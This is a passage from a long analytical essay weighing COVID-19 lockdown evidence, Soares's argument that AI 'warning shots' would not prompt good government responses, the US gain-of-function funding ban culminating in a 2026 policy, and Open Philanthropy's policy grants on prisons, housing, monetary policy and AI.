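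The statistics regulator did find a fault in the number. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's summary treated the result as established fact. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Connah replied for the Inquiry, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" had been too strong, but that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence, not one model. That is a fair defence of her main finding. But the 23,000 is an estimate of what Britain lost by introducing both sets of measures a week late, so it can't show how much of that loss an earlier legal order would have prevented.

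Other critics doubt that the legal order mattered much. Paton cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. He also cites a study in *Health Economics*, which found that countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. The 3% reduction is relative to milder policies like Sweden's, under which many people were already avoiding each other. Comparing countries by when they acted can also mislead, because governments facing the worst outbreaks had the most reason to act early.

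The statistician Simon Wood has a more direct argument, that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns. The Independent puts the first peak in his analysis at around 19–21 March, but points out that infections fell fastest around 24–26 March, just after the lockdown began. If infections had stayed level at the peak, about 2,000 people a day would have caught a fatal infection, or 60,000 in a month. So voluntary caution may well have brought R down to 1, with the lockdown helping to push it lower. The two came within days of each other, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

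The government's behaviour that autumn is harder to defend. In September Boris Johnson, the prime minister, rejected a call for a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, then ordered a national one six weeks later. About 70,000 people died in the second wave. Honigsbaum, in *Lockdown Redux*, cautions that nobody can know how much the delay contributed to those deaths, but Hallett called Johnson's indecision "inexcusable". By September ministers had six months' experience of the virus, yet they still waited until the danger was plain, as the LessWrong post would suggest.

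### The costs, and the people who objected

Hallett also found that none of the United Kingdom's four governments had a plan for ending the first lockdown or had looked hard enough at what closing schools would do to children. Martin, Kan and Fink report in *Crisis Preparation in the Age of Long Emergencies* that economic output fell by a quarter within two months, and cite an estimate of £311–407 billion for the government's financial support over the whole pandemic. According to Simmons in *The Covid inquiry asked the wrong questions of Neil Ferguson*, Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who had advised the government, told the Inquiry that lockdown was "a failure of public health policy".

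Paton thinks the harm from lockdown far exceeds any plausible benefit. But if people were already staying at home by choice, the legal orders did less economic harm as well as less good. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, compared American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. They found that customer visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and that the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. A critic who credits voluntary caution with the fall in infections should also attribute most of the lost business to it. Schools are different, because parents could not choose to send their children to a closed school.

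The fullest American critique is *In Covid's Wake*, by the Princeton political scientists Macedo and Lee (2025). They argue that governments copied Wuhan's lockdown, set aside their own pandemic plans and never properly weighed the harms against the benefits. They find that, before vaccines arrived, American states with longer and stricter closures did not have clearly lower death rates. This counts against the view that the later closures saved many lives, although some of the strictest states, such as New York, had suffered terrible outbreaks before they closed anything. Tocqueville 21's *ABC Interview* (2025) summarises the book as a charge against a "laptop class" with comfortable home offices, whose restrictions fell hardest on ordinary Americans and the young.

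Frances Lee was the kind of pessimist the LessWrong post describes. She told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2025) that in early 2020 the virus "didn't look containable to me". She was mostly right over two years, but many governments contained it for a time in the spring of 2020.

The value of delay also bears on the dispute over the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists proposed to protect the vulnerable and let everyone else live normally. Peterson (2025), reviewing *In Covid's Wake*, accuses Francis Collins, the head of the National Institutes of Health, and his colleague Anthony Fauci of persuading news outlets and social media companies to ignore the scientists. The proposal was very badly timed. Pfizer announced its vaccine results five weeks later, so the infections it would have allowed that winter were the ones most worth postponing.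 Nobody knew that in early October, however, and the scientists were asking about harms of restrictions that officials had neglected. Collins largely conceded this in 2023, when he said that public-health officials had attached infinite value to saving a life and none to whether their policies disrupted people's lives, ruined the economy or kept children out of school.

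## Gain-of-function research after the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 most governments reacted strongly to a virus that was filling their hospitals. To prevent the next pandemic, however, they have to act when the danger is no longer visible. AI pessimists have paid most attention to gain-of-function research, laboratory work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists do it to learn how viruses might evolve and to help prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

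### Soares's argument

Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that Yudkowsky had co-founded. In early 2021 he advised effective altruists to do everything they could to improve pandemic policy, as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he argued against relying on a warning shot, a limited disaster that shows a larger danger before it arrives. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

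1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning, which cost tens of millions of lives and trillions of dollars.
2. Gain-of-function research should be easy to stop. Governments pay for much of it, no industry depends on it, and its support amounts to "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful".
3. Despite a "valiant effort" by people who wanted better policy, governments neither banned the research nor put serious money into protection.
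4. AI is much harder, because enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. Governments will therefore probably not respond well to a warning shot from AI.

Soares considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might go well with only a little help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The other was that sensible advisers were still too junior and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy for this, but asked why these advisers should be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

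John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had raised the same problem earlier in 2022. Someone had suggested that if an AI company demonstrated what its systems could do, governments would jointly prevent anyone from building dangerous ones. Wentworth asked how that would happen in a world that does not even ban gain-of-function research. One reader who read the whole discussion complained that nobody had answered him.

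In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that gain-of-function research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and that politics might have made the problem harder to solve than before the pandemic. They also gave a reason to expect the wrong response to an AI disaster. An AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster would be much weaker than the superintelligence they fear, so companies could blame the person who misused it or argue that a smarter AI would have been safer. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that a warning shot helps only if people in government have prepared the right response beforehand.

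### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 policy

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first wanted to keep the details secret, then agreed to publication. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, complains in *Biosomething* that the board consisted mainly of university professors and that the possibility of a catastrophe "went completely under the radar".

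In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH allowed exceptions, including one for a study that Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher in North Carolina, had already started. In December 2017 the NIH ended the pause, and the health department began reviewing risky proposals one by one. A Senate bill to permanently end funding for such experiments stalled in 2021. The Biden administration published a broader oversight policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later.

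On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called the new policy the first explicit prohibition.

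The prohibition applies to an experiment that has, or runs a substantial risk of having, any of seven outcomes and could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines and drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the U.S. government policy does not cover all research:

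| Type of research | Position under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded, meets the definition | No funding |
| Federally funded, might meet the definition | Allowed if an independent board finds that it does not |
| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life-science money | No ban, but the institution must report it every year |
| Privately funded, at any other institution | No ban, though failing to supervise it may count against later applications for federal money |
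| Purely computational | No ban, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation "of concern" |
| In a country "of concern" | No American funding |

According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new law. Other countries can continue with their own money, though the policy encourages them to stop. Before the policy came out, Wain-Hobson wrote that no country prohibited the research. Strictly speaking, that is still true, since a privately funded American laboratory may continue it.

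Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish detailed guidance. The policy was due to take effect then, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects the agency stopped in 2025 on hold until the guidance and the independent board are both in place. There are 40 of these projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Scientists complain that tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

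### How much of the premise survives

In 2022 a reader asked Soares whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind about warning shots. The funding suspension came two and a half years later, and the lasting policy more than a year after that. Soares's third premise was broadly right when he wrote it, but a little too pessimistic, because in December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the White House to review its rules on this research. The 2026 policy is based partly on that law.

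The premise now needs rewording because the US government, which did the most to fund gain-of-function research, has stopped paying for the most dangerous kind, about six years after the pandemic began. When Yudkowsky and Soares called the research "largely unfettered" in August 2025, the American suspension had already been in place for three months. Their supplement mentions it only in a note, which says that the United States "does seem inclined" to stop funding the work. They were right that there was almost no international coordination, and there is still almost none.

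A six-year delay supports much of Soares's pessimism if AI advances quickly. A later president could also withdraw the policy as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

The ban's origins are awkward for both sides. Soares had asked whether sensible advisers would gain influence as they became more senior, but the ban came mainly from Republican anger about the pandemic. In April 2025 the White House put up a website declaring that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Trump signed his order less than three weeks later. As in the supplement's Iraq example, officials used a disaster to do something they already wanted to do, but many careful critics of the research had also been requesting this change for a decade.

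Some of those critics dislike the resulting policy. According to Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, one of the epidemiologists who proposed COVID-19 challenge trials, has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments but thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will frighten scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

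These complaints also count against the second premise, that the problem was easy. Although cutting off money is easy, it is hard to separate the few reckless experiments from ordinary microbiology, because biologists routinely change how microbes infect cells or resist drugs. The research also had more defenders than Soares allowed. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Olson's theory predicts this, since scientists' grants are at stake and the public hardly thinks about the subject. The NIH, which funded the research, also had a lot of influence over the rules for it. One participant in the debate with Wentworth thought AI might be easier in this respect, because no established agency yet controlled AI policy and officials kept asking what they should do.

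Soares had conceded that biosecurity experts might prefer other goals to a gain-of-function ban. One possibility is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can simply buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* summarises NIH guidance of 13 November 2026, under which federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy by July 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work it had cut, because it fears that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. If that is right, worry about AI has prompted some biosecurity action that the pandemic did not.

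### How valiant was the effort?

In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $30 billion over four years to prepare for pandemics. Congress gradually cut the money while negotiating a much larger bill, and the Inflation Reduction Act that passed in August 2022 contained none of it. The American economy lost about $2 trillion of output in 2020, so the plan would have paid for itself by preventing 1.5% of another loss that size. The administration then asked for $88.2 billion in its 2023 budget. Congress did not approve that plan either, though it gave the CDC about $760 million more than the year before.

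This is better evidence for Soares than gain-of-function research is, because people did campaign for the money. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by Gabe Bankman-Fried and funded largely by his brother Sam, the founder of FTX, made securing it a priority. One effective altruist who followed the negotiations judged that supporters had enough friends in the administration to get the money into the plan, but too little power to protect it from competing demands. Hardly any voters were asking for it. A political committee that Sam Bankman-Fried funded also spent more than $10 million in 2022 trying to get Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who campaigned on pandemic prevention, into Congress. Flynn finished a distant second in the Democratic primary in Oregon. FTX collapsed that November, and the lobbying group lost its main source of money.

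There is much less sign of a campaign against gain-of-function research itself. Readers who asked what anyone had tried got few answers. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote under Soares's post that even effective altruists working on biological risks were mostly not trying to stop such experiments. The LessWrong discussion *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* gives a possible reason. Its author vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity people saw easier ways to make progress, and doubted that they had thought of a ban as preparation for AI.

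The LessWrong user Vaniver replied that this hardly helped the optimists. If such an obvious policy was not worth attempting, he argued, policy probably couldn't achieve the much harder things that AI would require. That follows if biosecurity experts thought a ban was hopeless, but if they merely thought other measures would save more lives, we can infer little from their choice about what governments will do.

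Soares was also judging Guarding Against Pandemics after less than two years, which is early for a campaign seeking major legislation. An experienced observer of American politics told him that campaigners expect such legislation to take six to ten years, with several failures first. He cited a campaign to let Medicare negotiate drug prices, which took eight years and cost a charitable foundation about $100 million.

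A policy worker in Britain had the opposite experience to Soares and came out of the pandemic thinking that influencing policy was easy, effective and neglected. His only disappointment was that so few people were trying. The two accounts are compatible if Britain is easier to influence than the United States, or if he was asking for smaller things. Britain published a new biological security strategy in 2023, but it has not banned gain-of-function research either. Getting a civil servant to listen to a good suggestion about risk planning is a much easier test than the one Soares set.

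### What one failure can show

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecasting project, mostly agreed with Soares but thought one case was weak evidence. He pointed out under the post that a government can be bad at one task and good at another that is objectively harder. He put the chance of a sane response to AI at perhaps 10%, and asked for examples of governments handling something harder than COVID-19 well.

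How much the failure should change anyone's mind can be calculated. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that governments would respond well to an AI warning shot. Suppose too that governments capable of that would have banned gain-of-function research by 2022 with a probability of 40%, and other governments with a probability of 10%. The chance of seeing no ban is then 60% in the first case and 90% in the second, so the failure lowers the estimate from 30% to

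(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%.

If capable governments would have had an 80% chance of banning the research, the estimate falls to about 9%. This second assumption is close to the view of Soares, who thought a ban was so easy that any competent government would have managed it. The first assumption is more reasonable, given the evidence that scientists lobbied, definitions were difficult and there was no campaign.

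People answered Kokotajlo with several successes. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Y2K computer bug. From 1991 the American Nunn-Lugar programme paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, and it helped to deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads. NASA has found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. In all three cases officials acted on expert warnings before a disaster. But the officials did not have to make a powerful industry stop what it was doing, because the owners of the computers wanted them to keep working, Russia needed the money, and no industry stood to lose from the search for asteroids.

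Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, recalled that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg had studied successful bans and found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Human cloning fits this pattern, as do the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, which industry could replace, and chemical weapons, which armies had found of little use. Gain-of-function research has few enthusiasts, so Sandberg's rule implies that governments should have found it easier to ban than they did. The rule also implies that advanced AI would be hard to ban, because a great many people want it.

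Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is a better example of success at something hard. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. A commenter named Mau argued that this was harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since states had much stronger reasons to want bombs. Chan agreed, but credited the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to keep the weapons scarce and could pressure their allies. So a government's record on easy problems may matter less than whether the most powerful states see a problem as theirs. The United States announced controls on exporting AI chips to China the day after Soares's post, which suggests that it already saw AI as its problem.

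Nuclear history also contains a warning for optimists. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to tell President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government listened, and the United States raced to build one.

### Who was to blame?

Many scientists think COVID-19 spread to people from animals, while others think it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Fabian Schimpf, a commenter, argued that officials who believed it came from animals had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Another commenter, Roko, predicted significant action if anyone found strong technical evidence of a leak. Nobody has found conclusive evidence, but the American government acted once its leaders believed in a leak, which supports the idea that a government's response depends on what it blames for the pandemic.

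*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, another LessWrong post, draws a comparison with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident did not conclusively kill anyone, yet it led to stricter regulation, which the post blames for making new American reactors uneconomic. It predicts the same for AI, because people could blame a disaster on a famous technology company, whereas a natural disease leaves only "boring institutional failures" to blame. The post overstates the accident's effect, since American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before it. But it is right that politicians find it much easier to punish a company than to prepare for a virus.

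Blame for an AI disaster might also be unclear. One reader of that post imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city and experts disagreeing for years about whether an AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident had caused it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected people to conclude that a particular company's chief executive was evil and that AI in general was fine.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, gave two answers to the argument that the dispute over the virus's origin excuses governments' inaction. First, he said that governments had also neglected vaccines, which protect against both natural and engineered viruses, so uncertainty about the origin cannot excuse them. Second, he argued that it takes much less imagination to conclude that laboratories are dangerous after a pandemic that may have started in one than to conclude that superintelligence is dangerous after an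 accident with a weaker AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough. If there is only a 5% chance that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, its expected toll is 740,000 deaths, based on the WHO's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths. That is a strong argument for caution. However, a leak could also have involved a natural virus that scientists had collected, and a ban on enhancing viruses would not have prevented that.

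Another participant replied that the pandemic was terrible for people but did not threaten states. Many governments gained power from it, so they had little reason to fear that the research would harm them. He argued that an AI that could weaken a government's control would give them such a reason. He expected governments to react to AI, but would not predict whether the reaction would be helpful, harmful or random. He saw that uncertainty as a reason to work on policy, because advisers might influence the reaction.

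### Warnings to companies, and tasks without precedent

Several AI researchers thought Soares had picked the wrong audience. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah replied that they hoped a warning shot would mainly change the behaviour of AI companies, which might put more effort into safety. Thomas Larsen estimated the chance of a warning shot at under 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that society would shift substantial resources to safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough, for a combined chance of at most 5.6%. Habryka disputed the 80% and offered to bet against it.

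The forecaster Eli Lifland thought a warning shot was much more likely, at 75%. He gave a 50% chance that the AI safety community would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that it could get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then turn failure into success. The four numbers multiply to about 0.7%. The two forecasters were guessing quickly and defined the steps differently, but both put the chance of being saved by a warning shot below 6%. Lifland thought even his figure was high enough to matter.

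Soares's defenders answered all the historical examples by arguing that controlling advanced AI was harder than anything a government had ever done, so matching the best performance on record would not be enough. Yudkowsky explained the difference from nuclear weapons by imagining a bomb that produced a stream of gold, but ignited the atmosphere if anyone turned the stream up past some unknown point. Before treating governments as a main source of hope, the defenders wanted signs that reformers could make at least one government perform better than any in history. They still favoured modest efforts to improve policy, as long as no plan depended on those efforts.

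By that standard, Y2K and Nunn-Lugar are weak evidence about how governments would handle AI, but so is the failure over gain-of-function research. Even a prompt worldwide ban in 2021 would have been an ordinary success at a task Soares considered easy, far short of what his defenders think AI requires. Their pessimism therefore depends mostly on how difficult they expect AI to be. People who think a few powerful governments could make a large difference by slowing a handful of companies are asking for something closer to what governments have done before.

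## Open Philanthropy's policy grants outside AI

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, began paying for campaigns to change government policy years before Soares declared the practice run a failure. It grew out of a 2011 partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy gave 1Day Sooner its first large grant. By November 2025, when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it had directed more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

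### Paying for campaigns that will probably fail

Olson's theory that organised minorities beat scattered majorities is usually a reason to expect little from government. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, treated it as a reason to give money, because a donor can pay for the organisation that the weaker side lacks. In *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics* (2013), he observed that American farm subsidies survive because farmers are organised and taxpayers are not, and that would-be immigrants have no voice in immigration policy.

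*The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* also made politics look cheap. In it, Karnofsky put all American lobbying at about $3 billion a year, a tenth of what the National Institutes of Health spent on research. His most striking example was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use. The foundation's own evaluation estimated that this had cut the number of smokers by 5.3 to 14.2 million, at a cost of $49 to $132 each. But the foundation had worked for years alongside many other groups, and if it deserves only a tenth of the credit, the cost per smoker is ten times higher. Karnofsky had not checked the estimates. He found no systematic study of how often such philanthropy succeeds, and thought a good answer could take an enormous, long-term effort.

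Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how much good a policy change would do), neglectedness (how few others were working on it) and tractability (how likely the work was to make a difference). It looked for causes that stood out on one of these and did reasonably well on the others. Its *U.S. Policy* explains that the organisation was wary of relying much on tractability, because some political changes that had seemed impossible then happened quickly.

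Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund work with a 90% chance of failure. In one example, it treated a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal in value to preventing 500 for certain. The same reasoning applies to legislation. If a housing law would lead to 100,000 extra homes, each worth $50,000 more to society than it costs to build, the total gain would be $5 billion. A $500,000 grant that raised the law's chances of passing by one percentage point would then be worth $50 million, or 100 times its cost. The grant would break even if it raised them by a hundredth of a point.

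Nobody can distinguish a change of one percentage point in a law's chances of passing from no change. The calculation also assumes that the law is a good one. If there were a one in three chance that it would do $5 billion of harm instead, the grant would be worth about $17 million.

### Prisons and housing

In 2015 criminal justice reform looked like the most promising American cause because conservatives and progressives both wanted fewer people in prison, and state and local governments could act without Congress. Open Philanthropy spent more than $130 million on it over six years. In November 2021 it turned the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million to last three and a half years.

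Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that the team had influenced the field's priorities, attracted other major donors and contributed to "some notable wins". They did not estimate how many people it had kept out of prison. Congress passed a bipartisan reform of federal sentencing and prisons in 2018, but many groups had worked for it. Political support for reform then weakened. Murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020, and in 2022 San Francisco's voters removed a reforming prosecutor from office.

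Robinson and Berger thought charities in poor countries, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria, did more good per dollar. They did not say they had given up on changing policy. Open Philanthropy had originally looked for grants that did about 100 times as much good as giving the money to a typical American. From 2019 it looked for closer to 1,000 times as much, so the hypothetical housing grant above would have passed the old test and failed the new one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2022 that Open Philanthropy could have noticed much sooner that, by its own standards, criminal justice was a poor bet.

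Housing reform looked much less promising at first. Economists broadly agreed that zoning rules restricted building and raised rents, but voters took little interest. In March 2015, so few groups were working on land use that Open Philanthropy could not see enough work for one full-time employee (Karnofsky 2015, *Open Philanthropy Project Update*). An early grant let Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who campaigned in his spare time, campaign full time. He later founded California YIMBY, short for "yes in my back yard". Open Philanthropy gave the new group $500,000 for general support after its founders had sponsored a 2017 law that strengthened California's Housing Accountability Act, and added $2 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Land Use Reform* lists 44 grants worth more than $20 million, roughly a sixth of what criminal justice received before the spin-off.

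In 2025 California passed SB 79, which legalised apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Alexander Berger, who now runs the organisation, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it was perhaps the movement's largest victory and could lead to hundreds of thousands more homes. Two bills with a similar aim had failed, in 2018 and 2020. The seven years between the first attempt and the law fall within the six to ten that campaigners told Soares to expect.

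In 2025, however, YIMBY Law, a group that wants more building, examined several earlier Californian laws, including ones meant to turn dying strip malls into apartments, put affordable housing on church car parks and end single-family zoning. Ben Christopher, a reporter at the news site CalMatters, quotes the group's finding that the laws had had "limited to no impact on the state's housing supply". The finding is credible because the group badly wanted the laws to work. Legislators had attached conditions about wages and affordable units, partly to win over organised groups, and these conditions made many projects unprofitable. SB 79 took effect only in July 2026, so nobody yet knows whether it will do better.

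California has had more success with small second homes in back gardens, which now account for about a fifth of its new housing permits. But the state began legalising those in 2016, before California YIMBY existed. The group also had other backers, including the payments company Stripe, and one state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 79 and both of the bills that failed before it. Open Philanthropy can fairly claim to have helped a movement start early, but no one knows how many more homes were built as a result.

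### The Federal Reserve and Haitian farm workers

The macroeconomic programme started from the belief, shared by Sumner and Yudkowsky, that central banks had kept money too tight after 2008. Open Philanthropy thought a percentage point of unemployment did much more harm than a point of inflation, and that US Federal Reserve officials treated a point of inflation as the worse of the two. From 2014 it supported Fed Up, a campaign for lower interest rates run by the Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive advocacy group. The grants totalled at least $4.5 million by 2020.

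Open Philanthropy's *Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2016)* (2016) gives an unusually frank account of what the grant had achieved. The campaign had met 10 of the 12 presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks and reached the front page of the New York Times. Soon after one meeting, the Fed announced a new advisory council of community representatives. Open Philanthropy thought the campaign was very likely responsible, though it had no direct evidence. It also thought the campaign had barely affected the choice of three new regional presidents, and doubted that it had changed policymakers' views. It called the grant unusually risky because experts disagreed and the campaign might provoke opponents into organising. It planned a proper evaluation after the next recession, and considered searching the transcripts of the Fed's 2016 meetings, due out in 2022, to see whether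 officials mentioned the workers they had met.

By 2018 unemployment had fallen, and Open Philanthropy said in *Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2018)* that it was "less confident" about the right policy for the moment. It gave another $1.2 million anyway, so that the campaign would still exist when a recession came. When one came in 2020, the Fed cut rates to zero within weeks, and that August it announced that it would let inflation run somewhat above 2% after periods below it. Both moves were in the direction Fed Up wanted, but inflation then reached 9% in 2022.

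That year, *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the funder's 2021 grants to groups pressing for more stimulus had been harmful, if they had any effect. Its author guessed that the programme had still done more good than harm since 2014, and that its contribution to inflation was small. One reader objected that the post never connected the grants to any decision. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who credits the same grants with the quick recovery.

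Other readers were more troubled by how the funder had chosen a side. Karnofsky had told the journalist Ezra Klein that it was backing "a particular set of values", under which full employment matters a great deal to anyone who cares about all people equally. One commenter pointed out that officials who feared inflation would also say they cared about everyone, and might disagree only about the economics. As in Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example, an outsider who thinks an institution is making an obvious mistake has to be right about both the subject and the institution's incentives, and in monetary policy the right answer changed within a few years.

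Immigration offered some of the largest gains of any cause, because a worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn many times as much. It was also among the hardest causes to make progress on, since only the federal government can change the rules. An early grant of about $1.5 million helped Haitians get seasonal visas for farm work in the United States. The economists Michael Clemens and Hannah Postel studied a small group of these workers and found that their labour was worth about fifteen times as much there as in Haiti. Clemens had advised the funder on its migration grants, so this was not an independent evaluation, but a gap of that size is plausible. In January 2018 the Trump administration removed Haiti from the list of countries whose citizens could get these visas.

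### Why the AI money went elsewhere

Open Philanthropy also began funding work on AI in 2015, but it supported hardly any campaigns for particular laws. Its best-known early grants paid mostly for research and expertise.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | Research grants on AI safety |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | A new academic research centre |
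| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | General support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | $55 million | Policy research and advice for officials |

Despite the rationalists' opinions of government, distrust probably doesn't explain these grants, since Open Philanthropy was also paying for campaigns on prisons, zoning and interest rates in the same years. The largest grant, to CSET, would have been wasted if officials could not use good advice. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run an intelligence research agency, and he joined the White House staff in 2021. CSET researchers recommended restricting China's access to chip-making equipment well before the United States did so in October 2022. That doesn't prove the government acted on their advice, because many people in Washington already wanted to be tougher on China.

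A bigger reason is that housing campaigners could ask a legislature to allow apartments near stations, while there was no agreed equivalent for AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the organisation's grants on AI governance, explained in late 2020 that it was very hard to identify policy goals that would clearly improve the outcome, because the same measure might help or harm depending on facts that nobody knew yet.

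Fear that advocacy would backfire probably mattered too. Coefficient Giving warns that a badly run campaign can set back the policy it is meant to promote. But this fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy knowingly took that risk on Federal Reserve policy, where it at least had a view about which direction to support.

There were also very few people to fund, and there seemed to be plenty of time. Berger recalls that in 2015 hardly anyone was thinking deeply about the risks of advanced AI, so the organisation paid to train people and start research groups. One programme it backed in 2019, which became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, has since trained hundreds of researchers. More than 80% went on to work in AI safety and security, some in government. He believes that without this work the field could not meet the demands it now gets from companies and policymakers.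 This approach suits a problem decades away, but it looks riskier the sooner powerful AI arrives.

Many effective altruists therefore acted as though policy was tractable while others in the same circles wrote that it was not. The two groups disagreed less about the odds than this suggests. Open Philanthropy expected Fed Up to fail, and Soares's defenders supported modest efforts on policy. A donor with dozens of campaigns can lose most of them and still succeed overall if one works, but someone who believes that a single failure over AI would kill everyone can't offset that failure with other successes. Berger's assessment of pandemics is also closer to Soares's than to an optimist's. Open Philanthropy had supported biosecurity groups before COVID-19, but he writes that the global response was "deeply suboptimal" and that most of the necessary reforms have still not happened.

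### Policy funding in 2026

The organisation no longer lists criminal justice, macroeconomic policy or immigration among its main focus areas. Housing remains, as part of an "abundance and growth" fund that started in 2025 with at least $120 million to spend over three years. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth* also lists clean energy, clinical trial reform and state capacity among its interests, so the funder now pays for work on both the FDA critics' complaint and Cowen's remedy. Its annual giving passed $1 billion in 2025, and BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it* reports that it expects to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027.

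## The UK AI Safety Institute

When Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI in 2015, there were few experts to hire. The British government started recruiting them in 2023. Its AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 (AISI under both names), tests the most capable AI models, often before companies release them. It is the best counterexample to the claim that governments can't understand advanced AI, but it can't force companies to do anything.

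### From economic growth to safety

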